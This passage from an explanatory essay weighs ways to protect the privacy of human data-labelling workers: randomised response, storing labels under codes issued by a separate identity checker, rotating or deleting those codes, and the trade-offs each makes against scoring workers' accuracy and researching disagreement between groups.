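q ≥ 1/2 − c / (2(2k − 1)L)

With c at $2, L at $10 and ε at 1, the threshold falls from 40% to 28%, so honesty becomes the better choice for more of the workers who expect to disagree. But careful reading also does less to prevent a mismatch. If a $5 penalty was just enough to make a worker read both answers, it would have to rise to almost $11 to have the same effect, and that would restore the old pressure to conform. For a worker who cares only about her score, randomised response at ε = 1 has the same effect as cutting the penalty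 by 54%, which a platform could do directly.

The case for randomised response is stronger when a worker fears exposure rather than a low score. In a country that punishes blasphemy, she may not care about a few dollars but may care a great deal whether a leaked file proves she preferred a blasphemous answer.

### Keeping names and labels in different places

Simpler measures leave the label unchanged but make it harder to match to a name. CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit workers on MTurk, can replace each worker's Amazon ID with an encrypted one in the file researchers download. Researchers can still use the encrypted ID to approve work, pay a bonus or exclude somebody from a later study, and only CloudResearch needs to know which Amazon ID it stands for.

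A labelling platform could extend this idea to identity checks:

1. An independent identity checker examines the worker's documents and issues a random code. It tells the platform only that the code belongs to a real person with, for example, a medical licence.
2. The platform stores labels and quality scores under the code.
3. The platform tells a payment company how much it owes each code, and the payment company pays the worker.

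A thief would then have to break into both the platform and the identity checker to match workers' opinions to their passports. Mercor's data loss shows why this protection is valuable. It protects workers much less if one company owns both databases, if a court orders the platform and the identity checker to hand over their records, or if workers identify themselves in what they write.

Changing a worker's code regularly would limit how much anyone could learn from one file. A worker who gives 1,200 labels a year would have only 100 under each code if it changed every month. The platform could carry her quality rating over as a broad grade, since an exact score might reveal which new code was hers. It could still exclude the small number of people who repeatedly use chatbots by asking the identity checker not to issue them another code. But a hundred labels on one subject can reveal an opinion,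 so sensitive projects might need a new code for each batch.

The platform could also delete the link between codes and people once it has paid the workers and the time for disputes has passed. Tax records need names and amounts, but not which answers a worker chose. However, workers could then no longer withdraw their labels or prove that an old attack was part of an assignment.

These measures reduce the harm from a leak, but they would not make a worker more candid if she fears a low score.

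### What scoring and research need to link

A platform has to link many labels from one worker to score her accuracy, and randomising those labels makes her much harder to assess. If a worker is right 90% of the time and the software randomly flips her labels at ε = 1, her recorded answers match the answer key only 68% of the time. Her chance of passing the ten-question gold test described earlier falls from 93% to 34%.

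Gold questions about plain facts reveal little about a worker's opinions, so a platform might want to leave those answers unflipped. But the software would then have to distinguish gold questions from the rest, and a worker who inspected it might learn which they were. Testing workers separately before the project starts would avoid this problem, but it would not catch anyone who becomes careless later. A platform could also score the true labels under a code, then randomise them before passing them to the developer. This would protect workers from the developer and anyone who steals its files, but not from the platform.

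Research on disagreement needs labels linked to workers' personal details. Randomised response still allows comparisons between large groups. At ε = 1, a true gap of 30 percentage points between two groups appears as 14. A researcher can scale it back up because the flipping rate is known, whereas the rate at which workers give false personal details is not.

Flipping labels at random to protect privacy reduces precision most for small groups. If 70% of 50 workers from a religious minority prefer an answer, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with true labels and 29 with labels flipped at ε = 1. The true share could then lie anywhere between 41% and 99%, so a developer couldn't tell whether most of the minority prefers the answer. Yet majority labels tend to hide these workers' views, and these workers are the easiest to identify when a dataset lists each worker separately.

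Developers could let outside researchers analyse linked labels on a secure server instead of publishing them. The researchers could compare groups and study how consistently individual workers choose, and export only totals that cover enough people to hide each individual. Workers would still have to trust the developer with the linked data, but the public could not download it.
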